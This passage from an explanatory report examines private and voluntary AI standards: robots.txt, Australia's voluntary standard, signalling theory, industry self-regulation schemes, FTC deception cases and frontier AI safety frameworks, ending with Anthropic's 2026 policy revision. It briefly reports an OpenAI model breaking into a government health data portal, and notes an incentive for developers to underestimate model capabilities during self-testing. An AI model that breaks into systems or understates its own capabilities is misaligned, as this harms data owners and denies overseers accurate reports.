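Search engines can strengthen that impression. One web search for the draft's title returned the official page and ten copies on five other servers. Four of the copies were on Shanghai Jiao Tong University's server, including Hillier's first version, from May. Brazil's internet domain registry also has the May version, and a server at KAIST, a South Korean university, has Hillier's August version.

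These institutions run mirrors, servers that copy entire collections so that people can download files quickly and still find them if the original site fails. They did not pick out the draft or endorse it. The IETF makes mirroring easy by offering its drafts through rsync, a program that keeps one folder identical to another. Mirrors can also keep old versions in circulation. The May version had a stated expiry date of 14 November 2026, and Hillier had replaced it twice by then. The IETF itself archives every version, so an expired draft is no longer active but stays online.

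The copies make private AI standards hard to count. Hillier's draft would appear eleven times in a tally of search results, three times in a tally of versions and once in a tally of titles. The tally of titles would also add *Essential Eight Verified*, which has much the same structure. Neither would count if only texts approved by a recognised body qualified. A total therefore means little unless whoever compiled it gives the search date, the definition of a framework and the rule for duplicates. Even a careful total would measure how many texts people have written, which may have little to do with how many anyone follows.

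### robots.txt, a standard that began with its users

An informal text can become a real standard if enough people use it. A well-known example is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the parts of the site that search engines' crawlers (programs that read web pages) should not visit. Martijn Koster, a webmaster, wrote the initial standard in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his site, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019).

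Koster had posted a proposal the year before, and people on a mailing list about robots suggested changes. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) describes the result as a consensus reached on 30 June 1994 between most robot authors and other interested people. The document also warns that it is not an official standard and that nobody enforces it. Three days after the consensus, Koster (1994) reported in *ANNOUNCE* that most robots then in operation already used the method or soon would.

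Robots.txt spread partly because the people who had to obey it had helped write it. A site owner could create the file in a few minutes and check the server's logs to see whether a crawler followed it. Crawler operators also benefited, because a site owner who could keep their crawlers out of one folder had less reason to block them altogether.

Official status took much longer. In 1996 another member of the list complained that they needed official web standards to refer to the method, and Koster rewrote it in the IETF's format in *RFC, draft 1* (Koster, 1996). The method still had no official status in 2019, when Google noted that developers had interpreted it somewhat differently over the years. The IETF published *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) as RFC 9309. It defines the file's syntax more precisely and adds instructions for handling errors and storing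 copies of the file. The RFC went through public review and represents the consensus of the IETF community, but a crawler's operator can still ignore it.

RFC 9309 began as an individual Internet-Draft, as Hillier's text did. By then, however, robots.txt had been in use for more than two decades, so reviewers could see where its wording had caused trouble. Hillier's draft does not name any organisation that has issued or received a VRO. The draft was only three months old at its latest revision, so this does not prove that it has failed, but there is no record of use yet to check its claims against.

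### Australia's voluntary standard

Governments also use the word "standard" loosely. In September 2024, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard*. The department wrote it in consultation with industry, and no formal standards body adopted it. Its ten "guardrails" include assigning responsibility for AI, managing risks, testing systems, keeping people in control and maintaining records. It uses the word "must", though it is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. In a disclaimer, the government declines to guarantee the standard's accuracy or accept liability for losses from relying on it.

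The standard could gain wider influence in two ways. It included procurement guidance, so that organisations using AI could write the guardrails into contracts with their suppliers. It also set expectations for future law, since its first nine guardrails closely followed mandatory ones that the government was considering for high-risk uses. The tenth mandatory guardrail would have required conformity assessment, but the voluntary standard instead asked organisations to engage with the people their AI affects. Companies could therefore prepare for most of the expected law without having anyone check their work.

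On its website, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources went much further, claiming that businesses that complied with the standard would "also comply with international laws" because the standard's language aligned with international standards. That doesn't follow, because ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, the main texts the department aligned its standard with, are not laws, and the European Commission found 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management duties. According to the standard itself, Australian organisations may also need to comply with foreign laws.

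The government replaced the 2024 standard after about a year. In October 2025, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which reduced the ten guardrails to six practices and dropped the word "standard" from the title. The department describes the change as an evolution. The law firm White & Case, in *Australia launches new AI guidance*, called the quick replacement somewhat surprising and thought it put the planned mandatory guardrails in doubt. Any company that had advertised compliance with the 2024 standard was left citing a superseded document.

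In July 2026, the Australian government used the word "standard" in a different sense. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and the ministers responsible for industry and technology, Ayres and Charlton, announced "Australian Standards for AI" that the government expected to make law early in 2027. Most of the rules they described concern large data centres, which would, for example, have to underwrite their own new power supply. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, a new office set up on 15 July is responsible for designing and legislating the standard.

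Proposed safety rules for the most capable models followed in November, after an OpenAI model broke into a government health data portal in June. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The planned law would require companies to report such incidents quickly, maintain security controls and allow independent evaluation of their models. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) adds that a new regulator could impose significant penalties, which the department could not do under its voluntary standard.

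## When a self-declared claim carries information

Australian companies could announce that they followed the 2024 voluntary standard without anyone checking. Many of those announcements may have been true, but a careless company could make the same claim as a careful one. Economists have a theory of when buyers can learn something from such a claim. Researchers have also studied voluntary schemes in the chemical industry and on the internet, where outsiders could compare companies' promises with their conduct.

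### Spence's job applicants

The theory began with the labour market. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers employers who can see how much education applicants have but not how productive they are. In a simple version of the model, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive. A year of it costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers, who find studying easier, only 0.5.

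Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else. Studying that long costs a less productive worker 1.5, leaving 0.5, which is less than the 1 available without studying. It costs a more productive worker only 0.75, leaving 1.25, so studying is worthwhile. Employers can then tell the two groups apart. If they required only half a year, both groups would study and employers would learn nothing.

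Education works as a signal in this model because it costs more for workers who lack the quality employers want. *Signalling (economics)*, a reference article on the model, adds that this cost includes possible penalties as well as the expense of producing the signal. Penalties are crucial for claims of conformity because anyone can type "compliant with standard X" on a website for almost nothing. Unless liars face a penalty later, they can make the claim as cheaply as anyone else.

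### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a company can gain $500,000 in extra sales by claiming to meet an AI safety standard. The controls the standard requires cost $300,000. A false claim costs only $20,000, perhaps for template policies and a badge. If someone exposes the lie, the company pays a $5 million penalty.

A company that complies gains $200,000 ($500,000 − $300,000). One that lies gains $480,000 minus the expected penalty, which is $5 million times the chance of detection.

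| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Gain from lying | Gain from complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $480,000 | $200,000 |
| 2% | $100,000 | $380,000 | $200,000 |
| 5.6% | $280,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 9.6% | $480,000 | $0 | $200,000 |

With no chance of detection, the honest company is $280,000 worse off than the liar. Complying becomes the better choice once the chance of detection passes 5.6%.

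A 7% chance of detection would not stop every false claim, because some companies would have to pay much more than $300,000 to comply. A company that had to spend $600,000 rebuilding its product would lose money by complying, so its realistic options are to lie or stay silent. Lying remains profitable for it until the chance of detection reaches 9.6%. Most of the remaining false claims would therefore come from the companies furthest from meeting the standard, which are the ones buyers most need to avoid.

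These thresholds are for a company that keeps the $500,000 after it is caught and can cover its losses. If it lost those sales too, the upper threshold would fall to about 8.7%. A start-up with $1 million can't lose more than that, so deterring it would take a 48% chance of detection.

### What a buyer should believe

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much a buyer can learn from a claim. If 40 out of 100 AI suppliers meet a standard, a buyer who hasn't yet seen any claims should put the chance that a given supplier complies at 40%.

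Suppose a buyer knows that 40 of 100 suppliers comply with a standard, but not which ones. If all 100 claim to comply, the buyer's estimate that any one of them does stays at 40%. If instead all 40 compliant suppliers make the claim but only 6 of the other 60 do, 40 of the 46 claims are true, so the estimate for a supplier that makes the claim rises to 87%. The buyer can also rule out the 54 suppliers that make no claim, because every compliant supplier makes one.

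A claim can even count against the company that makes it. Suppose only 8 of the 40 compliant suppliers claim compliance, while 24 of the other 60 do. Only a quarter of the claims are then true, so the buyer should trust a claimant less than an average supplier. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, shows that, in general, a certification is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy companies obtain it more often than untrustworthy ones do.

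### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. Its reputation had suffered during the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

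The codes specified what companies should do but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association the results, signed by their chief executives. The results did not need outside verification. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association did not expel anyone for falling short.

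King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked anyway. US law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, which gave them data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business.

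Members polluted more than comparable non-members, so an outsider who took membership as a sign of a cleaner company would have been wrong on average. This difference does not prove that the programme attracted polluters, because the association had made it compulsory for companies that already belonged to the association. But the companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 also polluted more than those that stayed out.

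Membership didn't seem to speed up improvement either. In one analysis, members cut their emissions more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, so the study does not establish that the programme slowed members' progress. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at roughly the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside attention to non-members.

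Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more fully. That would cast more doubt on the finding about who joined than on the finding about improvement, since a company's reporting habits probably changed little from year to year.

The industry later tightened the programme. In 2002 one of its representatives told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that the industry had replaced the old codes with a management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*).

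### TRUSTe's privacy seals

Unlike Responsible Care, whose members assessed themselves, TRUSTe was an outside organisation that sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is responsible for consumer protection, endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation.

Edelman checked about half a million popular websites against results from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. (Edelman sat on its advisory board.) SiteAdvisor's software signed up to each site with a fresh email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

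Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) proved untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. TRUSTe had certified 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites but only 0.17% of the trustworthy ones, so the seal failed Edelman's condition. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when the comparison covered only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which had more ways to fail the tests.

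TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when Edelman circulated an earlier version, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. It could also have objected that SiteAdvisor was testing for something else. TRUSTe's rules restricted neither software downloads nor the number of emails, so a site could follow every rule and still send its users large amounts of junk mail. Edelman answers that consumers took the seal as a sign of good business practice in general. Both points can be true, in which case many certificates were accurate but still misled the people who relied on them.

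TRUSTe did little to police the sites it had certified. Edelman found reports of only two revocations in ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything. In 2004 it investigated a company called Gratis Internet and found nothing wrong. New York's attorney general later showed in court that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its own privacy policy.

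If the seal was worse than useless, consumers should eventually have learned to ignore it and websites should have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that some consumers learned slowly and judged the seal by the sites that held it earlier. TRUSTe began with a few reputable companies. None of the 28 sites it certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006. These figures rest on the assumption that sites had not changed their behaviour in the meantime.

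BBBOnLine, a rival seal run by the Better Business Bureau, did better. It required applicants to belong to a local bureau and examined them in more detail than TRUSTe did. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy, about 1%, though with so few sites the difference from other websites was not statistically significant. The extra checking was slow, so applicants had to queue, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates when it closed the scheme to new applicants. TRUSTe, which had lighter checks, grew far more easily.

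### False claims of Safe Harbor membership

Safe Harbor was a 2000 agreement between the European Commission and the US Department of Commerce. American companies could receive personal data from Europe if they certified to the department that they followed seven privacy principles. The department published a list of members but did not check their practices.

Connolly (2008), in *The US Safe Harbor*, reviewed every entry on the Safe Harbor list. Only 1,109 of the 1,597 entries belonged to current members. The rest were duplicates, irrelevant entries or lapsed registrations. Connolly then checked one principle, on enforcement and disputes, and found that only 348 organisations met its basic requirements. Many had no accessible privacy policy, or had one that did not mention Safe Harbor. Others sent dissatisfied customers to arbitrators who charged between $120 and $1,200 an hour, with a four-hour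 minimum.

A further 206 organisations claimed on their websites to be members when they were not. More than half of these claims had been false for over a year. Seal schemes such as TRUSTe's had vouched for 36 of the 206, so a buyer who looked for a second opinion could have been misled again. Another 24 organisations claimed that the Department of Commerce or the EU had certified them, though neither certified any organisation.

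False claims of Safe Harbor membership rose to 331 in 2010 and 427 in 2013, though much of that increase was probably due to the scheme's growth. In *EU/US Safe Harbor*, Connolly (2013) told the European Parliament that about one in seven public claims of membership was false, and that the proportion had been similar for years.

False claims of membership are very easy to detect, because anyone can compare a website with a public list. Connolly's lists of false claimants went to the US authorities, with little effect. By 2013 the FTC had brought six cases over false membership, all in 2009 and all against small companies, and had imposed no actual sanctions. With no penalty, the expected penalty in the earlier example would be zero even if detection were certain.

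### Nuclear power stations

Self-regulation has a better record in the American nuclear industry. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that inspects its members' power stations. They cite a 1994 book by Joseph Rees, who concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

INPO had the advantage of dealing with a small number of companies, and government regulation limited competition between them, so they had less to gain from cutting corners on safety. A public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, could also punish a company that ignored INPO. INPO twice passed its assessment of a member to the commission, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. Plant managers therefore had good reason to act on a bad INPO report.

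Rees studied one industry in depth, without a comparison group like King and Lenox's non-members, so we can't separate INPO's effect from what the commission would have achieved alone. The study does suggest that an industry's own inspectors can be effective when a regulator backs them.

### When a false claim is illegal

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC can use it against misleading statements about any product, including AI. The agency does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive, so a company that advertises an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate it never received is at risk even if the claim was an honest mistake.

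*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) explains that the FTC has narrowed its approach to AI since 2025. The agency has pulled back from restricting AI tools that users might misuse. In December 2025, for example, it set aside its own order against Rytr, a writing service that customers could have used to produce fake reviews. It still pursues companies that misdescribe what their AI can do.

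Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the law firm Benesch, the company advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC found it was 53%, about as good as a coin toss. The final order, which Hudson Cook's *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims* dates to August 2025, required Workado to notify its customers, keep records and stop making claims without reliable evidence, but the company paid no penalty.

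Other companies have had to pay, though often much less than the announced amount. The FTC accused Air AI of misleading small businesses about its services and the money they could earn. The settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to suspend most of it because the company and its operators could not pay. They owe $50,000 and may no longer market business opportunities. In August 2026, the FTC finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total (FTC, 2026). They had sold advertisers an AI service that supposedly listened to conversations through people's devices. According to the FTC, the service did not listen to any conversations, and the firms were reselling email lists.

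A $50,000 penalty would not deter the lie in the earlier example, which was worth $480,000, even if detection were certain. A penalty the size of Cox's $880,000 share of the payment would deter it only if the chance of detection were above about 55%. Bans, compliance monitoring and bad publicity further deter a company that hopes to stay in business, but may matter little to one that is about to close.

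The FTC also brings few of these cases. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three that the agency filed over deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026. It is hard for the agency to obtain money when deception is the only charge. DLA Piper (2026) explained in a May note on the Cox case that without a settlement, the FTC would have had to win an administrative order and then sue again in federal court.

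None of these cases involved a claim to follow an AI safety standard. The closest precedents are probably the 2009 Safe Harbor cases, in which companies falsely claimed to belong to a scheme. A policy statement the FTC proposed in July 2026 is somewhat closer to the subject of safety. Under it, an AI company could be guilty of deception if it misrepresented how often its system gives inaccurate answers, and a fine-print disclaimer would not be a defence.

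Deception law is easiest to apply to definite statements. The FTC could disprove "Our model refused 99% of dangerous requests in an independent test," but not "We take safety seriously." Connolly described a similar problem with Safe Harbor, where the FTC's authority depended on a company's public promise, so a company that published no privacy policy was harder to pursue than one that published a policy and broke it. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise an AI company to promise less, or more vaguely.

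### Five conditions of enforceability

People sometimes follow a text that nobody can enforce. Most crawler operators, for example, followed robots.txt because it was easy to follow and useful to them. Enforcement matters when a company would gain by claiming to follow a text while ignoring it. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), King writes that effective programmes tend to have outside pressure, clear and impartial evaluation, third-party checks and a forum for revising the rules. King's list and the cases above suggest five conditions that a standard has to meet before anyone can enforce it.

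1. The requirements are determinate. Two competent assessors with the same evidence should reach the same verdict. Under Responsible Care's pollution code, a company could arguably have complied by using less paper in its offices.

2. An independent assessor applies them. Responsible Care members graded themselves, and TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about their own practices. Fees from the assessed company need not ruin an assessment, since BBBOnLine charged them too, but in an experiment in Gujarat, India, auditors reported factories' pollution more truthfully when the factories no longer chose and paid them.

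3. The assessor has sufficient access. King and Lenox could study chemical plants only because the law forced the plants to report their emissions, and Edelman needed software that installed programs and waited for junk mail. Someone who had read only the companies' policies would have missed both results.

4. Failure has a consequence. The penalty and the chance of incurring it must together outweigh the gain from lying, and somebody must be willing to impose it. This can make even self-assessment credible. The EU's AI Act allows it for many high-risk systems, but authorities can fine companies that break the rules. Safe Harbor's false claimants had little to fear even after Connolly had identified them.

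5. The company has no unilateral right to rewrite the text. Otherwise it can cure a breach by editing the rule. Safe Harbor's protection was enforceable only while a company kept the promise in its privacy policy, and Connolly observed that companies revised these policies constantly. Rules for AI will need revision as the technology changes, but a company bound by them should need someone else's agreement, and the old version should still apply to what the company did while it was in force.

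## How company safety frameworks became an industry norm

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy on when it would stop building more powerful AI, and kept the right to rewrite it. A policy that its developer can rewrite fails the last of the five conditions of enforceability. Yet by December 2025 eleven other developers had published similar policies, mostly before any law required them to. In these documents, which the industry calls safety frameworks, a developer names the capabilities that would make its models dangerous, explains how it will test for them, and says what it will do if it finds them.

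### How a private text gains followers

In *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Green distinguishes two ways private bodies come to set rules for others. States can delegate authority to them, as when the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard and gives the result legal effect. Private bodies can also gain what Green calls entrepreneurial authority by writing rules without a mandate and persuading others to defer to them. One of her examples is the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a method of counting a company's emissions written by an environmental institute and a business association. It saved companies from inventing their own methods, and ISO later built a standard on it.

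Publishing early also helps a company shape the norm. *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli's study of ISO, IEC and the board that writes international accounting standards, argues that whoever first presents a detailed proposal tends to shape the rule and can keep existing practices, while latecomers pay to change theirs. In those cases everyone ended up with one common text, whereas AI developers each write their own. A latecomer in AI therefore doesn't have to adopt a rival's rules, but it may still have to answer the questions that the rival chose.

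### The proposal and its first adopter

The idea of company safety frameworks came from METR, a non-profit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls working with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea. "Scaling" here means making AI systems more capable. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asks a developer to specify which capabilities its current protections can handle, how it will test for more dangerous ones, when it will pause, and how outsiders can verify that it is keeping these commitments.

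One of METR's examples is a model that could guide a terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer would have to stop users from getting that help and stop thieves from taking the model's weights. It should not deploy the model, even internally, if it couldn't control the use, and it should build no more models with that ability until it could secure the weights.

METR designed the proposal to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI and to people who thought it was too early to worry. A developer would pause only if tests found danger, so each side could expect the tests to prove it right. METR also hoped that regulators would later draw on companies' experience and warned that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

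Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR, then called ARC Evals, published its own explanation of such policies. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired its policy. It hoped that other developers would adopt the framework too, starting a "race to the top" in which companies competed to solve safety problems.

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic (2023) placed its current models at level 2. Level 3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate on their own. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic would have to make the model's weights hard for criminals to steal. It could release the model only if leading experts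 had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release if its models advanced faster than these protections.

Anthropic had the advantage that Büthe and Mattli describe. Its level 2 measures were largely ones it already used or had promised the White House that July, so it could follow its own policy from the start at little extra cost.

### Two summits and a deadline

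The British government soon spread the idea further. It was preparing an AI safety summit for 1 and 2 November 2023 and asked leading developers to publish their safety policies beforehand. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described nine kinds of practice to help readers judge those policies. The first was "responsible capability scaling", which included setting risk thresholds in advance and preparing to pause. The government stressed that the practices were in no particular order and that it was not requiring any of them. Still, an official document now contained much the same idea, less than six weeks after Anthropic published its policy.

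*Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's reply to the British request, said the company would like all frontier developers (those building the most capable models) to adopt such policies. OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) claimed that its policy had encouraged both. This is plausible, since both companies also tied safeguards to capability thresholds, but they also had the British request and METR's arguments to consider.

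At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish safety frameworks. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Signatories such as South Korea's Naver and the United Arab Emirates' G42 had to produce a framework or visibly break a promise made in front of governments.

This pressure was more effective at getting companies to publish frameworks than at improving their content. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI's first draft, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version came in August, six months after the deadline. By METR's count in December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon,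 xAI and NVIDIA. At least eight of the twenty signatories therefore had not published one.

Ideas also spread as people moved between organizations. About a year after Anthropic adopted its policy, Karnofsky began spending a lot of time advising the company on it. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, and later led its rewriting.

### What the frameworks share

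METR compared the twelve frameworks under nine headings. A framework counts as covering an element even if its commitment is weak.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Frameworks with it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Which abilities would call for stronger protection | 9 |
| Weight security | How it will keep the model from thieves | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | How it will prevent dangerous use | 12 |
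| Halting deployment | When it will hold back a model | 9 |
| Halting development | When it will stop building one | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How tests will bring out everything a model can do | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Who will oversee the policy | 12 |
| Updates | How it will change the policy | 12 |

All twelve developers thus explained how they might change their policies, but only eight set conditions for halting development.

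The wording of the thresholds suggests that companies read each other's work. Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covered models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree. OpenAI set its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at meaningful help for novices, whom it defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. G42 referred to someone with only introductory biology experience. Amazon's term, "Critical Capability Thresholds", is very close to Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". Some of these similarities could instead come from shared advisers or the shared subject.

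The most common dangers in the frameworks are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. To test for biological weapons risk, a developer might give novices a laboratory planning task and compare the results of those with and without the model's help. Testers must also get past the model's trained refusals, because someone who stole the model could remove them. Otherwise, the developer may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

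Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer strengthens its protections. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release. One with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Safeguards during development matter because thieves or careless employees can misuse an unreleased model.

Not every framework fits this pattern. Cohere's covers malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, which are more ordinary problems for its business customers. xAI relies heavily on numerical test scores, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible. A customer told that a supplier "has a frontier safety framework" therefore still has to find out which dangers the framework covers and whether the supplier would ever stop developing or deploying a model.

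### How METR turned its description into a template

METR started *Common Elements* in August 2024 as a description of existing policies. In August 2025, it followed with *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a model text for a hypothetical developer. METR based the draft mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, with *Common Elements* as a second source. In November, it added material from a new Californian law.

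A company can copy the text and fill in the gaps, one of which reads "Add justification for chosen trigger points". One of the more specific passages sets a threshold at a model that can solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would have to protect the model's weights against most malicious attackers.

METR released the template into the public domain, so companies may use it without acknowledgement, which makes its influence hard to trace. The template is useful to a smaller developer that can't afford a team of policy specialists. It could also help a company produce a convincing framework without thinking much about its own models. METR warns that it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, and that it would not recommend the template in the absence of regulation.

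METR's roles make it harder to tell how much the companies really agree. It proposed the original components, advised companies, chose the headings for comparing their policies, and used the comparison as a source for its template. If future frameworks share METR's nine elements, some of that agreement may come from copying rather than separate judgements about what safety requires. Copying is not a defect in itself, but twelve similar documents are weaker evidence for an idea when the companies drew on the same source.

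### The author's right to amend

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic's board could change the text after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors. Anthropic had to publish changes before they took effect but did not need anyone outside the company to agree to them.

Anthropic changed its own safety policy several times before the large revision of 2026. The first policy required tests at least every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest round three days late, and extended the interval to six months. It also disclosed that tests in one area had not been designed to provide the safety margin it had promised, and replaced that requirement with informal estimates. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet calculate the margin reliably. Both reasons may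 be sound, and Anthropic reported the lapses itself, but it still loosened requirements it had failed to meet.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, though the same revision added new thresholds. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its level 3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. It explained that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the relevant dangers mostly did not depend on stolen weights. Anthropic activated its level 3 protections that same month.

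### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which omitted that commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that could help a team of experts create a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which developers should show that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to misuse or steal the model. This would probably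 require security against state-backed thieves. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following such recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was a collective action problem. If it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reported the remark.

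Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would alert governments to the danger, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth.

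The strictest protections might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND that found security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky thought that Anthropic might reach the relevant thresholds within two years. To meet the old requirements in that time, he thought, it would have to pause, perhaps for years, or restrict its models so much that the effect would be similar.

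Karnofsky added that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to underestimate its models' capabilities, because admitting that they had crossed a threshold could have stopped the company's work. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but such an incentive is risky when a company tests its own models.

Version 3.0 added requirements that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in certain cases, and a roadmap of safety goals that it will grade itself on. Anthropic also promised to delay development if it has a clear lead over its rivals and can't yet show that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its leading rivals can show this and it can't. Anthropic decides whether either condition is met, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

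### Was it ever a promise?

Defenders of the change point out that the commitment had always had exceptions. In 2023, METR proposed letting a developer continue if others were racing ahead and it had exhausted other ways to stop them. The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the second version widened this exception. The wider exception, which was in a footnote, applied if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

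Anthropic had promoted the commitment much more prominently than the exception. In its 2023 reply to the British government, it called the pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Karnofsky, an adviser to the company, concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He says he pushed for about a year to remove the wording, and outsiders were relying on it for much of that time.

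As a condition of its exception, METR had also said that a developer using it should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic rewrote its policy before reaching the higher thresholds, and so avoided having to make this declaration. Karnofsky now thinks METR's language was too dire, because a company may have neither proof that its models are safe nor good evidence that they are dangerous.

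In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted any AI company's safety promises. Gallagher recalled that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund were more sympathetic, but feared that other companies would use Anthropic's decision to justify weakening their own frameworks without becoming more transparent in return.

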